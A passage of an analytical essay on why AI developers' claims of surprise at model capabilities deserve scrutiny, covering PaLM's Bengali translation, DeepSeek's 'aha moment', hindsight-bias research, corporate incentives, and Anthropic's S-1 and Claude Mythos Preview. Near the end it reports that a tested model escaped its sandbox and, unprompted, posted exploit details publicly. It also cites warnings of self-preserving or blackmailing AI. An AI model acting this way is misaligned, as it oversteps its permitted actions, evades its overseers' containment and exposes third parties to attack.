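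As other outlets repeated the story, they changed who had said what. Quartz wrote that Manyika had discussed how the system taught itself Bengali without training in the language. Analytics India Magazine's *Did Google Bard Really Learn Bengali On its Own?* presented Pelley's sentence as a quotation from Pichai. The clip spread again on social media in early 2026, and NDTV's *Amid Claims Around Sentient AI, Sundar Pichai's Comment On Models "Unexpected Capabilities" Viral Again* (2026) credited Pichai with the description of the Bengali model, though it added that the model had already been trained on a huge multilingual dataset. Readers of any of these versions would have thought the claim came from Google and trusted it as inside knowledge.

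### The claim Pichai did make

Pichai had made a more precise claim a year earlier, when he demonstrated PaLM answering questions in Bengali at Google's 2022 developer conference. BuzzFeed News quotes him as saying that the model had "never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English". He added that nobody had explicitly taught it to translate.

The audit contradicts the first of these statements. Briakou and colleagues found 43,046 English–Bengali sentence pairs in PaLM's training data, spread over 16,138 excerpts. In two cases the label "Bengali:" came before the text, which is the format researchers commonly use to ask a model to translate. Some of the pairs will be errors, because the team checked quality only for French and expected its tools to be less accurate for some languages. But almost all of them would have to be errors for Pichai's "never" to be true.

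He may well have believed it. Google had not deliberately added translations, and the audit appeared in May 2023, a year after his speech. Developers easily go from saying that they added no translations, which they know from their own decisions, to saying that the training data contains none, which they can know only by searching it.

The audit also supports part of what Manyika said, because a very small amount of Bengali in the prompt made a large difference. With a standard prompt that named the languages in English, PaLM's translations from English into Bengali scored 27.8 on chrF, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap in short strings of characters with a human translation. About a third of its answers were not in Bengali. When the researchers wrote each language's name in that language, the score rose to 43.5 and nearly all the answers were in Bengali. Five example translations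 in the prompt raised it to 47.2. PaLM's score for French under the same conditions was 70.7, and although such scores are not strictly comparable between languages, "all of Bengali" looks like an exaggeration.

Finding translations in the data does not prove that the model learned to translate from them. To test whether it did, Briakou and colleagues trained smaller versions of PaLM, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, on the same mixture of languages. They repeated the training with the translations removed, then with all bilingual text removed, and finally with English text only. Each time they added other text to keep the total amount the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English with no examples in the prompt. The common languages are French, German, Spanish and Italian, and the rare ones include Bengali.

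| Training data | 1 billion parameters, common languages | 8 billion, common languages | 8 billion, rare languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 | 2.6 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 | 2.0 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 | 2.9 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 | 0.4 |

Translations made up only 0.5% of the smaller model's data, yet removing them cut its score by more than half. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, lost less than a tenth of its score. If the trend continues, PaLM, which is nearly 70 times larger than that model, may have depended very little on translations. This would favour Post's account, in which the model combined what it had learned about each language separately. But the researchers did not retrain PaLM, and the 8-billion-parameter model could hardly translate from the rare languages under any conditions, so the experiment does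 not settle how PaLM learned to translate Bengali.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the "aha moment"

When a developer keeps its training data secret, outsiders can sometimes test a version of the model from before a particular training stage. If that version already has the skill, the stage did not create it. Researchers used this method to test one of the most widely repeated claims of surprise of 2025.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, in which the model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. DeepSeek gave the model no worked examples of reasoning at this stage. At an intermediate point in training, the model interrupted a solution with "Wait, wait" and wrote that this was "an aha moment". In a passage of its report reproduced in *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), DeepSeek described this as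 an aha moment for the researchers too, and a reminder of the potential of reinforcement learning to "unlock new levels of intelligence". The report illustrates it with a single response.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that when this base model was given 500 mathematics questions in R1-Zero's prompt template, it already produced a fair number of self-reflections, with words such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often, but the answers in which it did so were not necessarily more accurate.

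Studies of other models suggest the same. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) found such phrases in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that handles images and text, before any reinforcement learning of the kind in question. Its measure of their frequency was 6.07 for that model and 11.98 for MM-EUREKA, which had received such training. Answers containing the phrases were slightly less accurate in MM-EUREKA, at 18.68 against 20.17. *Logic-RL* (2025) followed a model through training on logic puzzles and found reflection and checking by the tenth step. The typical words then became steadily more frequent, without a jump.

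Kou and colleagues examined 18 reinforcement-learning runs that started from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". Accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet the word remained almost absent in 17 of the runs. One model went from 10.8% to 91.4% and used the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens, although the low starting score partly reflects an unsuitable prompt. By contrast, 13 of 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on written-out reasoning began using the word when their base models had not. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model much better at mathematics without teaching it to write "wait", and a model that writes "wait" has usually learned the word from its training data.

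These findings refute the strong version of DeepSeek's claim, that reinforcement learning created self-reflection from nothing. They do less damage to a weaker version, that it made self-reflection more useful. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with a deliberate arithmetic error. The base model wrote "wait" after 47% of the solutions with an error and 20% of those without. After reinforcement learning the figures were 74% and 25%, so the model had become better at telling mistakes from correct steps. Experts also labelled a small sample of sentences without knowing which version of the model had written them. The estimated share that really revised something rose from 1.3% before reinforcement learning to 15.9% after it. OLMo-3 is far smaller than DeepSeek's model, and Kou and colleagues warn that they did not test reinforcement learning at the scale of the leading models.

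Testing the base model also cannot show where DeepSeek-V3-Base learned to write "Aha". Only the training data could show that, and DeepSeek has not released it. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that even the problems for R1-Zero's reinforcement learning came from "unknown sources". R1, the finished model that the public used, is a poor example of an untaught skill because DeepSeek fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning before the reinforcement learning began.

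DeepSeek's researchers may still have been surprised to see self-reflection during training if they had not looked for it in the base model. They already had that model and could have avoided the surprise by running a few hundred questions through it. Kou and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone who reports an aha moment state how often the base model already wrote self-reflective words.

### What training data can reveal about expectations

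If an audit finds examples of a skill in the training data, the developers were wrong to say they never trained the model on it, but they may still have been surprised by how good the model was. The audit provides almost no evidence about what they expected, because datasets this large contain a little of almost everything, and an auditor will usually find traces of a skill whether or not the developers expected it.

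The amount of relevant text is more informative, provided that the developers knew it beforehand and could base a forecast on it. Google's Bengali case is an example. Briakou and colleagues found that the number of excerpts in a language closely predicts the number that contain translations, with a correlation of 0.94. About 1.75% of the French excerpts contained translations. The same rate would mean around 14,500 of the 826,933 Bengali excerpts did too, which is close to the 16,138 they found. French happens to be a good guide here, since the rate ranged from 0.2% for Serbian to 4.5% for Lao, but even the Serbian rate would have given well over a thousand. Anyone at Google who knew how much Bengali was in the data could therefore have worked out that the claim "never seen parallel sentences" was very probably wrong.

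Google's staff would have found it much harder to forecast the quality of the translations. Even if they knew the amount of text, they also needed to know how well a model of PaLM's size would use it, and small models were little help because they could barely translate from Bengali's group of languages. The correlation surprised the researchers who found it in 2023, so probably no one had used it to make a forecast in 2022. A Google engineer could therefore have known about all the Bengali text in the data and still have been astonished by the demonstration.

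GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is the case where the training data gives the best evidence that a surprise was sincere. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it on millions of web pages and reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it had begun to learn tasks such as translation without explicit instruction. To test its French, they gave it a list of English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation, then a new English sentence and an equals sign. They took the first sentence it produced as its answer. OpenAI's announcement called the results on translation and three other kinds of task "surprising", though specialised systems did better.

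OpenAI had filtered non-English pages out of GPT-2's training data, but some French slipped through. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports about 10 megabytes of it, which is perhaps 1.5 million words, or fifteen novels, and a tiny part of the whole. A claim that GPT-2 had never seen French would therefore have been false, and OpenAI didn't make it. Its researchers reported the amount of French they had measured along with their surprise, so readers could judge how remarkable the result was.

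The PaLM experiment makes GPT-2's French look less remarkable, though OpenAI's researchers could not have known its result in 2019. Briakou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on English only, and it still scored 17.3 when translating from the common languages. They attribute this to foreign text that their filter missed and to similarities between languages that share an alphabet.

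They had also acted on their expectation by filtering out French pages before they saw any translations. A team that hoped for good French would have had little reason to remove them. The filtering doesn't show how likely the team thought a working translation was, and they may have done it simply to keep the data tidy. Still, because it came before the result, OpenAI could not have made the decision afterwards to make the surprise look more convincing.

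## How memory distorts past expectations

OpenAI's claim about GPT-2's French came with evidence from before the result, but few claims of surprise do. Most rest on what people at the company remember expecting, which even an honest engineer can get wrong. The best-known error is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to remember having thought it more likely than they did. Hindsight bias makes people report too little surprise, so it cannot by itself explain a developer's exaggerated claim. A smaller and more disputed body of research describes the opposite error, in which people insist after a startling outcome that they could never have expected it.

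### Judging an outcome one already knows

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiments in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). He gave students at two Israeli universities a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and listed four possible outcomes. One group estimated the probability of each outcome from the account alone. Four other groups read the same account plus a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Each group was given a different outcome, so three of the four read something false.

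In one version, the students who read no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Reading that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, and in every one, announcing an outcome raised the average estimate of its probability, with a mean rise of 10.8 percentage points.

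The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. One sentence in the account said that the British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who read of a British victory rated its relevance 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for those given no ending and 4.11 for those who read of a Gurkha victory. Similarly, an engineer looking back on GPT-3 may see the earlier model's 4% score on question answering as an obvious sign of what was coming, though it was a weak result at the time.

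Part of the rise may be reasonable, because a person who learns that a new drug worked may fairly conclude that its chances had been better than they looked. The mistake is to believe that one had seen this beforehand. Fischhoff tested for that mistake by telling 80 other students the outcome and asking them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points higher, on average, than those of students who had not been told.

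In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Outsiders who argue that a company must have seen a capability coming are in the same position, since they know that it came. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein, 2016) describes an extreme case from Italy, where a court sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in prison for failing to warn the public of an earthquake that killed 300 people. An appeal court later acquitted the scientists.

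### Remembering one's own forecast

A developer who claims to have been surprised has a slightly different task from Fischhoff's students, because the developer has to recall a judgement that he or she once made. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, studied this kind of recall directly. In early 1972, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students for the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao, without mentioning that there would be a second session. Weeks or months later, they asked the same students to recall their original probabilities, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. Finally, the students marked which of the events they believed had happened.

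For events that the students believed had happened, 67% of those who returned after about two weeks mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Among those who returned after three to six months, the share was 84%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened.

Lines that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data suggest that a student who had originally given an event a 10% chance would later remember giving it about 58% if the student thought it had happened, and about 13% if not. The 58% figure is uncertain because few unlikely events happened, and some points behind the lines rest on five or fewer answers. People who give an unusually low number once also tend to give a higher one the next time, whatever the outcome, but this would affect both figures and so cannot account for the 45-point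 gap between them.

Such a student's surprise would have fallen from 3.3 bits to 0.8. Fischhoff's first experiment implies a smaller distortion, since telling people the outcome roughly doubled the odds they gave it. With that distortion, a developer who had given a capability a 5% chance would remember giving it about 9.5%, which is 3.4 bits of surprise instead of 4.3.

The students later reported that 10% of the outcomes they had given no chance had come true, as had 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But they remembered giving a chance below 30% to almost none of the events they thought had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth worried that such errors would hinder learning. Someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50% may resolve to prepare better for events with even odds, and then be caught out again by the next 30% event. A safety team that misremembers its forecasts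 in this way would have the same problem with its next model.

Making a forecast did not seem to keep the students from misremembering it. Fischhoff and Beyth also asked students who had missed the first session what they would have predicted, and their answers showed much the same bias. A registered prediction is therefore useful because somebody can look it up. A researcher who wrote down a prediction in 2019 and describes it from memory in 2026 may be no more reliable than a colleague who never wrote one down.

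Learning about later models can distort the memory further. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 experiment in which people misremembered their estimates after learning the true values of other things in the same domain. An engineer who has since worked with GPT-4 and its successors has learned a great deal about how skills grow with scale, and that knowledge could affect their memory of what seemed likely before GPT-3.

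### How strong the evidence is

In 1977 Paul Slovic and Fischhoff extended the research to scientific results, the closest case to an AI laboratory's. They described experiments to people, told some of them how the first trial had turned out, and asked others to consider the same result as a possibility. Those who knew the result thought it more likely to recur in further trials than the others did. Readers of a research paper can therefore find its main result fairly obvious even though they would not have predicted it.

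A 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies by Guilbault and colleagues found an average hindsight bias of about d = 0.4. Here d is the difference between the average answers of people who know the outcome and people who do not, divided by the standard deviation. A d of 0.4 means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher answer than about two thirds of those who do not.

Recent replications disagree. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the Fischhoff experiment in which students tried to ignore the outcome. They found an effect size (d) of 0.60 among 890 people, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in the list of replications kept by FORRT, an open-science group. They also repeated Slovic and Fischhoff's study with 608 people and found a d of 0.40, according to FORRT's entry *On the psychology of experimental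 surprises*. But in *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference in a preregistered replication of Fischhoff's experiment with 431 Brazilians. An exploratory analysis pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. FORRT lists another failed replication from 2024.

These replications concern judgements about unfamiliar events or other people's experiments. There is less evidence about how scientists judge their own work, and it does not fit the standard account neatly. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* reports a 2026 study by Hartmut Blank and colleagues of 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences. If hindsight makes results feel expected, and registering a prediction guards against this, researchers who had registered theirs should have found their results less expected. The correlation was −0.01, practically zero. Blank and colleagues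 concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But the researchers may have had the bias without registration reducing it, as with the students who forecast Nixon's trips. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measured only how expected the results seemed afterwards, not how probable the researchers would have rated them at the start.

Subtracting a fixed number of points from every developer's recollection would therefore be a mistake, but hindsight bias is common enough to make an unsupported "we more or less expected this" poor evidence, particularly years after the event. Roese and Vohs (2012) add in their review that people can reduce the bias by considering other ways events might have turned out, and that new data visualisation tools may make it worse. For example, a smooth curve of GPT-3's scores, drawn after training, could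 make an engineer feel that the result had always been obvious.

### When a surprising outcome has the opposite effect

Mazursky and Ofir (1990), in *I could never have expected it to happen*, found that people who experienced a very unexpected event could remember their predictions as further from the outcome than they had been, exaggerating how wrong they were. This challenges the assumption that memory only shifts predictions toward the outcome. If memory worked only that way, a developer's statement of surprise would be stronger evidence than it looks, because the real surprise would tend to be larger than the reported one.

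Mark and Mellor disputed the finding in *We don't expect it happened* (1994). One objection was that the participants had rated the quality of a product. Hindsight bias concerns how likely an outcome seemed, and a shift in a remembered quality rating need not mean a shift in a remembered probability. A diner who eats a terrible meal at a famous restaurant might recall higher hopes than he had simply because anything seems good compared with that meal. In a reply, *"I knew it all along" under all conditions?* (1996), Mazursky and Ofir maintained that people may acknowledge their surprise at a highly unexpected outcome, and that this can remove or reverse hindsight bias.

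In *Does a surprising outcome reinforce or reverse the hindsight bias?* (1997), Ofir and Mazursky explain how surprise affects hindsight bias. In their account, people who learn an outcome normally fit it into what they already know so easily that they don't notice the change, and the outcome then seems to have been likely all along. A strong feeling of surprise interrupts this process. People take the feeling as a sign that the outcome was far from anything they had believed, and use it as a clue when working out what they must have forecast.

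The account predicts ordinary hindsight bias when an outcome is only mildly surprising and easy to explain, and no bias or a reversal when it is startling and hard to explain. Low probability alone apparently doesn't prevent the bias. In Fischhoff's first experiment, the least likely outcome was one ending to an account of a patient in therapy. Students who did not know the ending gave it an average probability of 6.3%, while those told it had happened gave it 12.3%. In general, the less likely an outcome had seemed, the more its announcement multiplied the odds. But students reading about a stranger's therapy have little reason to be astonished by any ending. The Nixon study contains a faint sign of the reversal. In one class, about 60% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to things that did not happen. Fischhoff and Beyth suggested that observers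 had openly expected some of these results from the trips, so their absence was a memorable surprise.

GPT-3's researchers already had an explanation for its ability to learn from examples, so they should show the ordinary bias and understate their surprise. A developer who reports a startling skill and says nobody understands where it came from is in the situation where Ofir and Mazursky predict the opposite, that people overstate their surprise. If they are right, the same engineer could overstate a surprise at launch and understate it three years later, once a good explanation is widely known.

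That makes the date of a surprise claim important, but the theory gives only limited support to the idea that developers remember being more surprised than they were. If surprise only removes hindsight bias, developers remember their expectations correctly. Memory would exaggerate their surprise only if the bias fully reversed, and researchers have disagreed about whether the original experiments showed such a reversal. Deliberate exaggeration is at least as plausible an explanation for an inflated claim.

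### Misjudging the experience itself

People can also fail to report a surprise because they never noticed that their expectation was wrong. Experienced programmers did this in a 2025 trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR paid 16 programmers to work on open-source software they already knew well. The programmers chose their own tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2025).

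Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%. After months of direct experience, they still estimated that it had reduced their time by 20%, when it had actually increased it. Many of them would presumably have been astonished to see the measured times.

The trial bears indirectly on surprise claims because it studied AI users rather than developers. It also measured how programmers misjudged their experience. METR had their forecasts in writing and did not test whether they could recall them. If a laboratory's staff expect a new model to be good at something and judge it by working with it, they could feel that they were right when a controlled test would show otherwise. They would then truthfully report that nothing had surprised them.

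METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and newer tools. Ten people from the original group took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. METR thinks that AI probably speeds programmers up more than it did in early 2025, and that the estimates are likely to be too low. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, complains that people have nevertheless cited the 18% as an established gain. The newer results do not overturn the earlier finding about self-assessment, and METR still warns that programmers' own estimates of their speedup can be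 quite unreliable.

### Whose expectation "we" describes

Nearly all of this research tests individuals, whereas claims of surprise usually come from companies. The "we" in OpenAI's announcement of DALL·E does not indicate how many people had an opinion beforehand, or how much they disagreed.

Suppose ten engineers train a model and, before testing it, would have given some capability these probabilities: 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60% and 70%. The capability appears. If a spokesperson says "we did not expect this", that is true of the eight engineers who thought it less likely than not, but false of the other two. The average probability was 26.5%, which corresponds to 1.9 bits of surprise. If an engineer who gave 5% writes the announcement, they might sincerely call the result astonishing (4.3 bits), while the engineer who gave 70% might just as sincerely write that the team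 had thought it would probably work (0.5 bits).

The right-hand column of the table shows a hypothetical case in which some of the engineers have left and a journalist interviews the rest a few years later. In this case, hindsight has doubled each person's remembered odds, about the size of the effect in Fischhoff's first experiment.

| Engineers the journalist can ask | Average probability they gave beforehand | Average probability they remember |
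|---|---|---|
| All ten | 26.5% | 37.5% |
| Six, after the four most doubtful leave | 39% | 53% |
| Eight, after the two most confident leave | 17% | 27% |

In the second row, the staff had on average given the outcome about one chance in four, but the company later remembers it as an even bet. The third row shows that departures can nearly cancel hindsight bias, leaving an average close to the original one by coincidence. Real departures are not random either. A journalist who asked only OpenAI's current staff what the company had expected of GPT-3 would miss Amodei and the other researchers who left for Anthropic.

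Stories of surprise are probably also retold more often. The engineer who gave 5% has a better story about the evening when the model first worked than the engineer who gave 40%, so colleagues and interviewers will ask to hear it again. New employees then learn the company's history from that story, and some may come to repeat it as something that "we" experienced. Within a few retellings, the press stopped attributing the Bengali story to its original speaker, and office anecdotes are harder to correct because they have no transcript.

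Written histories do not reliably solve the problem. Meuer (2022) notes that researchers have found hindsight bias in Wikipedia articles, whose readers may adopt it. An official history of a model, written after its success by people who know which experiments mattered, could similarly leave out experiments that pointed to a different outcome. In the example above, readers would then see a team moving steadily towards a result that eight of its ten members had thought unlikely.

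## What developers gain by claiming surprise or foresight

Memory can distort a surprise claim unintentionally, but a company can also distort one on purpose, often without saying anything false. In the example of the ten engineers, a press officer launching the model could quote the engineer who gave the capability a 5% chance, and an executive seeking investment could quote the one who gave it 70%. Both quotations would be accurate, but the company would have picked the expectation that suited each audience.

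### Why a company might claim either

A developer can advertise a model's power by saying that its capabilities were a surprise. If a model does something its makers didn't expect, readers may suppose that it can do much more, and some investors will react the same way. Journalists also get a better story than they would from a product that works as planned. The claim also helps a company that wants regulation, whether from conviction or because new rules would burden its smaller rivals more, since the case for testing models before release rests partly on developers' failures to predict what their models can do. If the model later causes harm, a record of surprise may help the company argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

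Foresight appeals to investors. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues counted scaling laws among the reasons to invest in large models, and the sums have grown since. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic has agreed to buy $475 billion of computing capacity over the next decade, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Executives who sign such contracts would rather not tell shareholders that they have little idea what the computing will produce. They also gain personally, because a reputation for being right about the last model makes it easier to raise money for the next.

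Whether a developer gains more by claiming surprise or foresight depends on the skill. An unexpected talent for translation is charming, but an unexpected talent for breaking into computers suggests that the developer is not in control of its product. Claiming surprise may also be more useful at a launch, and claiming foresight more useful once the model has succeeded. Ofir and Mazursky's theory of memory predicts the same shift over time, so a company that changed its story in this way would not necessarily be doing so for advantage.

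### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. The filing is 335 pages long, and nearly a third of those pages describe risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. SpaceX's risk section took up 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

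Several of the warnings are about capabilities that Anthropic might not foresee or notice. The New Republic quotes a warning that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", which could cause safety incidents or force the company to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic cannot guarantee it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the company's warning that future models could show "unexpected strategic or self-preserving behaviours".

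These sentences show that Anthropic's management considers late discovery possible. They give no probability, and lawyers would probably have included them whether the staff thought the chance was 2% or 50%. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Companies have good reason to do this, because shareholders can sue them for leaving out a serious risk, and listing one that never materialises does them little harm.

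The State of AI, a publication on the industry, gives the filing more weight than this. It argues that Anthropic had talked about existential risk for five years at little risk to itself, and that this had helped set its brand apart, whereas a company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus. That liability is a good reason to trust the filing's factual claims, such as the size of a contract, but a weaker reason to read much into its warnings, because it encourages companies to warn too much.

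The filing also counts against the view that Anthropic talks about danger mainly to attract investors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the industry blogger thezvi finds that the company plays the danger down "quite a lot". By this account, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, presents the problem of keeping models under control mostly as an ordinary business matter, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as it can. If talk of danger attracted investors, one would expect more of it in the document that offers them shares. Investors could still read about the danger in the newspapers, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the summary under her headline.

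### Foreseeability in law

In countries whose law derives from England's, a person who sues for negligence usually has to show that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen that kind of harm. Two cases show when a defendant's surprise is a defence. In the *Wagon Mound* case of 1961, a ship's crew carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and sparks from welding later set it alight. The ship's operator did not have to pay for the burned wharf, because it could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole in Edinburgh, and the explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because workmen who leave lamps beside an unguarded hole can foresee that a child might get burned, even if they could not have foreseen an explosion.

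*Hughes* is the more worrying precedent for an AI developer. Suppose a model breaks into a hospital's network by a method nobody had imagined. The method may have surprised the developer, but anyone in the industry could foresee that a model good at programming might help somebody break into a network. The test is also what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so being surprised doesn't help a company that was surprised only because it hardly tested its model.

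The warnings in a prospectus may even hurt the company's defense if someone sues over an injury. Anthropic told investors that emergent capabilities might be discovered only after deployment, so it would struggle to argue in court that they were unforeseeable. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* relays a report that a catastrophic incident could cause damages too large for Anthropic to insure against. How courts will treat autonomous systems is still uncertain, and IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic itself describes legal doctrines based on human decisions as unsettled when an automated system causes injury.

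A company that worries about lawsuits also has a reason to discourage its staff from writing down forecasts, which are the best evidence for checking a later claim of surprise. An internal forecast that gave a dangerous capability a 40% chance of appearing, for example, would be as useful to a plaintiff as to someone checking the claim.

### What Anthropic claimed about Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it would not make the model generally available. The company's security researchers reported that the model could find previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack a computer). One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

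Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", but their post also suggests that the untrained skills were not a surprise. Its conclusion describes exploit-writing as a largely mechanical process of chaining together well-understood techniques, and adds that "it should be no surprise" that language models are getting much better at it.

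The word "explicitly" still allows for indirect training. Anthropic had worked hard to improve its models' programming, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the improvements that help a model repair flaws also help it exploit them. They mention in a footnote that when they asked the model to attack some known flaws in Linux, it referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs, so its training data evidently included instruction in writing exploits. Google's claim about Bengali translation had the same problem.

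Press accounts added their own claims of surprise. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* opens with an email to Sam Bowman, the Anthropic researcher who made the "mystery box" comparison. In it, an early version of the model reported that it had broken out of its sandbox, the sealed environment where Anthropic was testing it. The article says the model did this "unexpectedly", but also explains that the researchers had asked it to try to break out and message Bowman. Although the researchers may well have expected the sandbox to hold, they had considered that it might not and set up a test. Only the model's next step, posting details of the exploit on public websites, was unprompted.

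### What Anthropic knew before the announcement

Some evidence about Anthropic's expectations does come from before April. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, says that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was concerned enough to hold a 24-hour internal review before letting its staff use the model widely, which it had never done before. Staff got access on 24 February. A review takes time and interrupts people's work, so it is better evidence of an expectation than a remark in a press release. However, it shows only what Anthropic expected once training was under way, and the concern was about general capability and the damage a model might do inside the company's own systems. It does not show how good at hacking anyone expected the finished model to be.

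Carlini and colleagues recall writing "last month" that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and then report how much better Mythos Preview is. The earlier statement described Opus 4.6 and was not a forecast about its successor, though readers could easily mistake it for a forecast that failed. Carlini and colleagues also wrote it in March, when Anthropic's staff had already been using an early version of Mythos Preview for at least several days.

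The size of the jump depends on the test. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times, or in 72% of its attempts. According to Understanding AI, the test left out several of the browser's defences, and most of the successes used two flaws that Mozilla has since repaired. On CyberGym, a benchmark of attacks on real software, the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* in the newsletter *The Batch*.

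In Anthropic's regular trial on about a thousand open-source projects, Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes in the two mildest categories, and Mythos Preview caused 595, a little more than twice as many. Opus 4.6 never took complete control of a program, but Mythos Preview did so ten times. This is the pattern the Stanford group described. An engineer who followed the crashes could have been much less surprised than a colleague who followed complete takeovers.

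### Why Anthropic held the model back

In March, before the announcement, *Fortune* obtained a draft of Anthropic's blog post. Understanding AI quotes from a copy that it could not verify, which describes a large model that would be "very expensive for us to serve" and expensive for customers too. The draft predates the launch, so it is a useful check on the official explanation, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic expected, because its writers already had the model.

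Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations, mainly ones that build or maintain important software, access to the model at five times the price of Opus 4.6. The system card says the decision was largely due to the model's hacking skills. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (May 2026), Cheng, Lucas and colleagues wrote that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into the parts of an attack and assemble them.

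Understanding AI found the safety case credible but suggested two more motives. Anthropic may have been short of computing power, since its annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $30 billion in less than two months and it was already limiting use at busy times. It may also have wanted to keep competitors from studying the model. Some critics suspected that Anthropic was building excitement about a product it was not ready to sell, with a share offering in mind.

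Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, about eight weeks after it unveiled the model. That timing fits the critics' suspicion, but unveiling the model in almost any month would have fit it too, because a leading AI company is nearly always raising money or preparing to.

A company's claims are usually more convincing when it withholds a product that customers want, because it appears to be making a sacrifice. Anthropic's decision is less convincing because the company was short of computing power and may not have been able to serve many more customers anyway. Its later actions give some support to its stated reason. In April it said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this kind widely. In June Anthropic (2026) described a successor released in two forms, one of them for general use with safeguards that block high-risk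 work in biology and cybersecurity. That sequence would also make sense if the company had simply been waiting for more computers.

OpenAI had similarly held back a model in 2019. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to produce convincing misinformation, so it first released only a weaker version, then released the full model that November. According to Understanding AI, the fear proved overblown. OpenAI withheld the model because it wrote fluently, which is close to what the company had trained it to do. The skills that OpenAI had reported being surprised by were others, such as translation. A developer can therefore sincerely believe that a model is dangerous even if the model didn't surprise it and the belief turns out to be wrong.

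### What outside tests could settle

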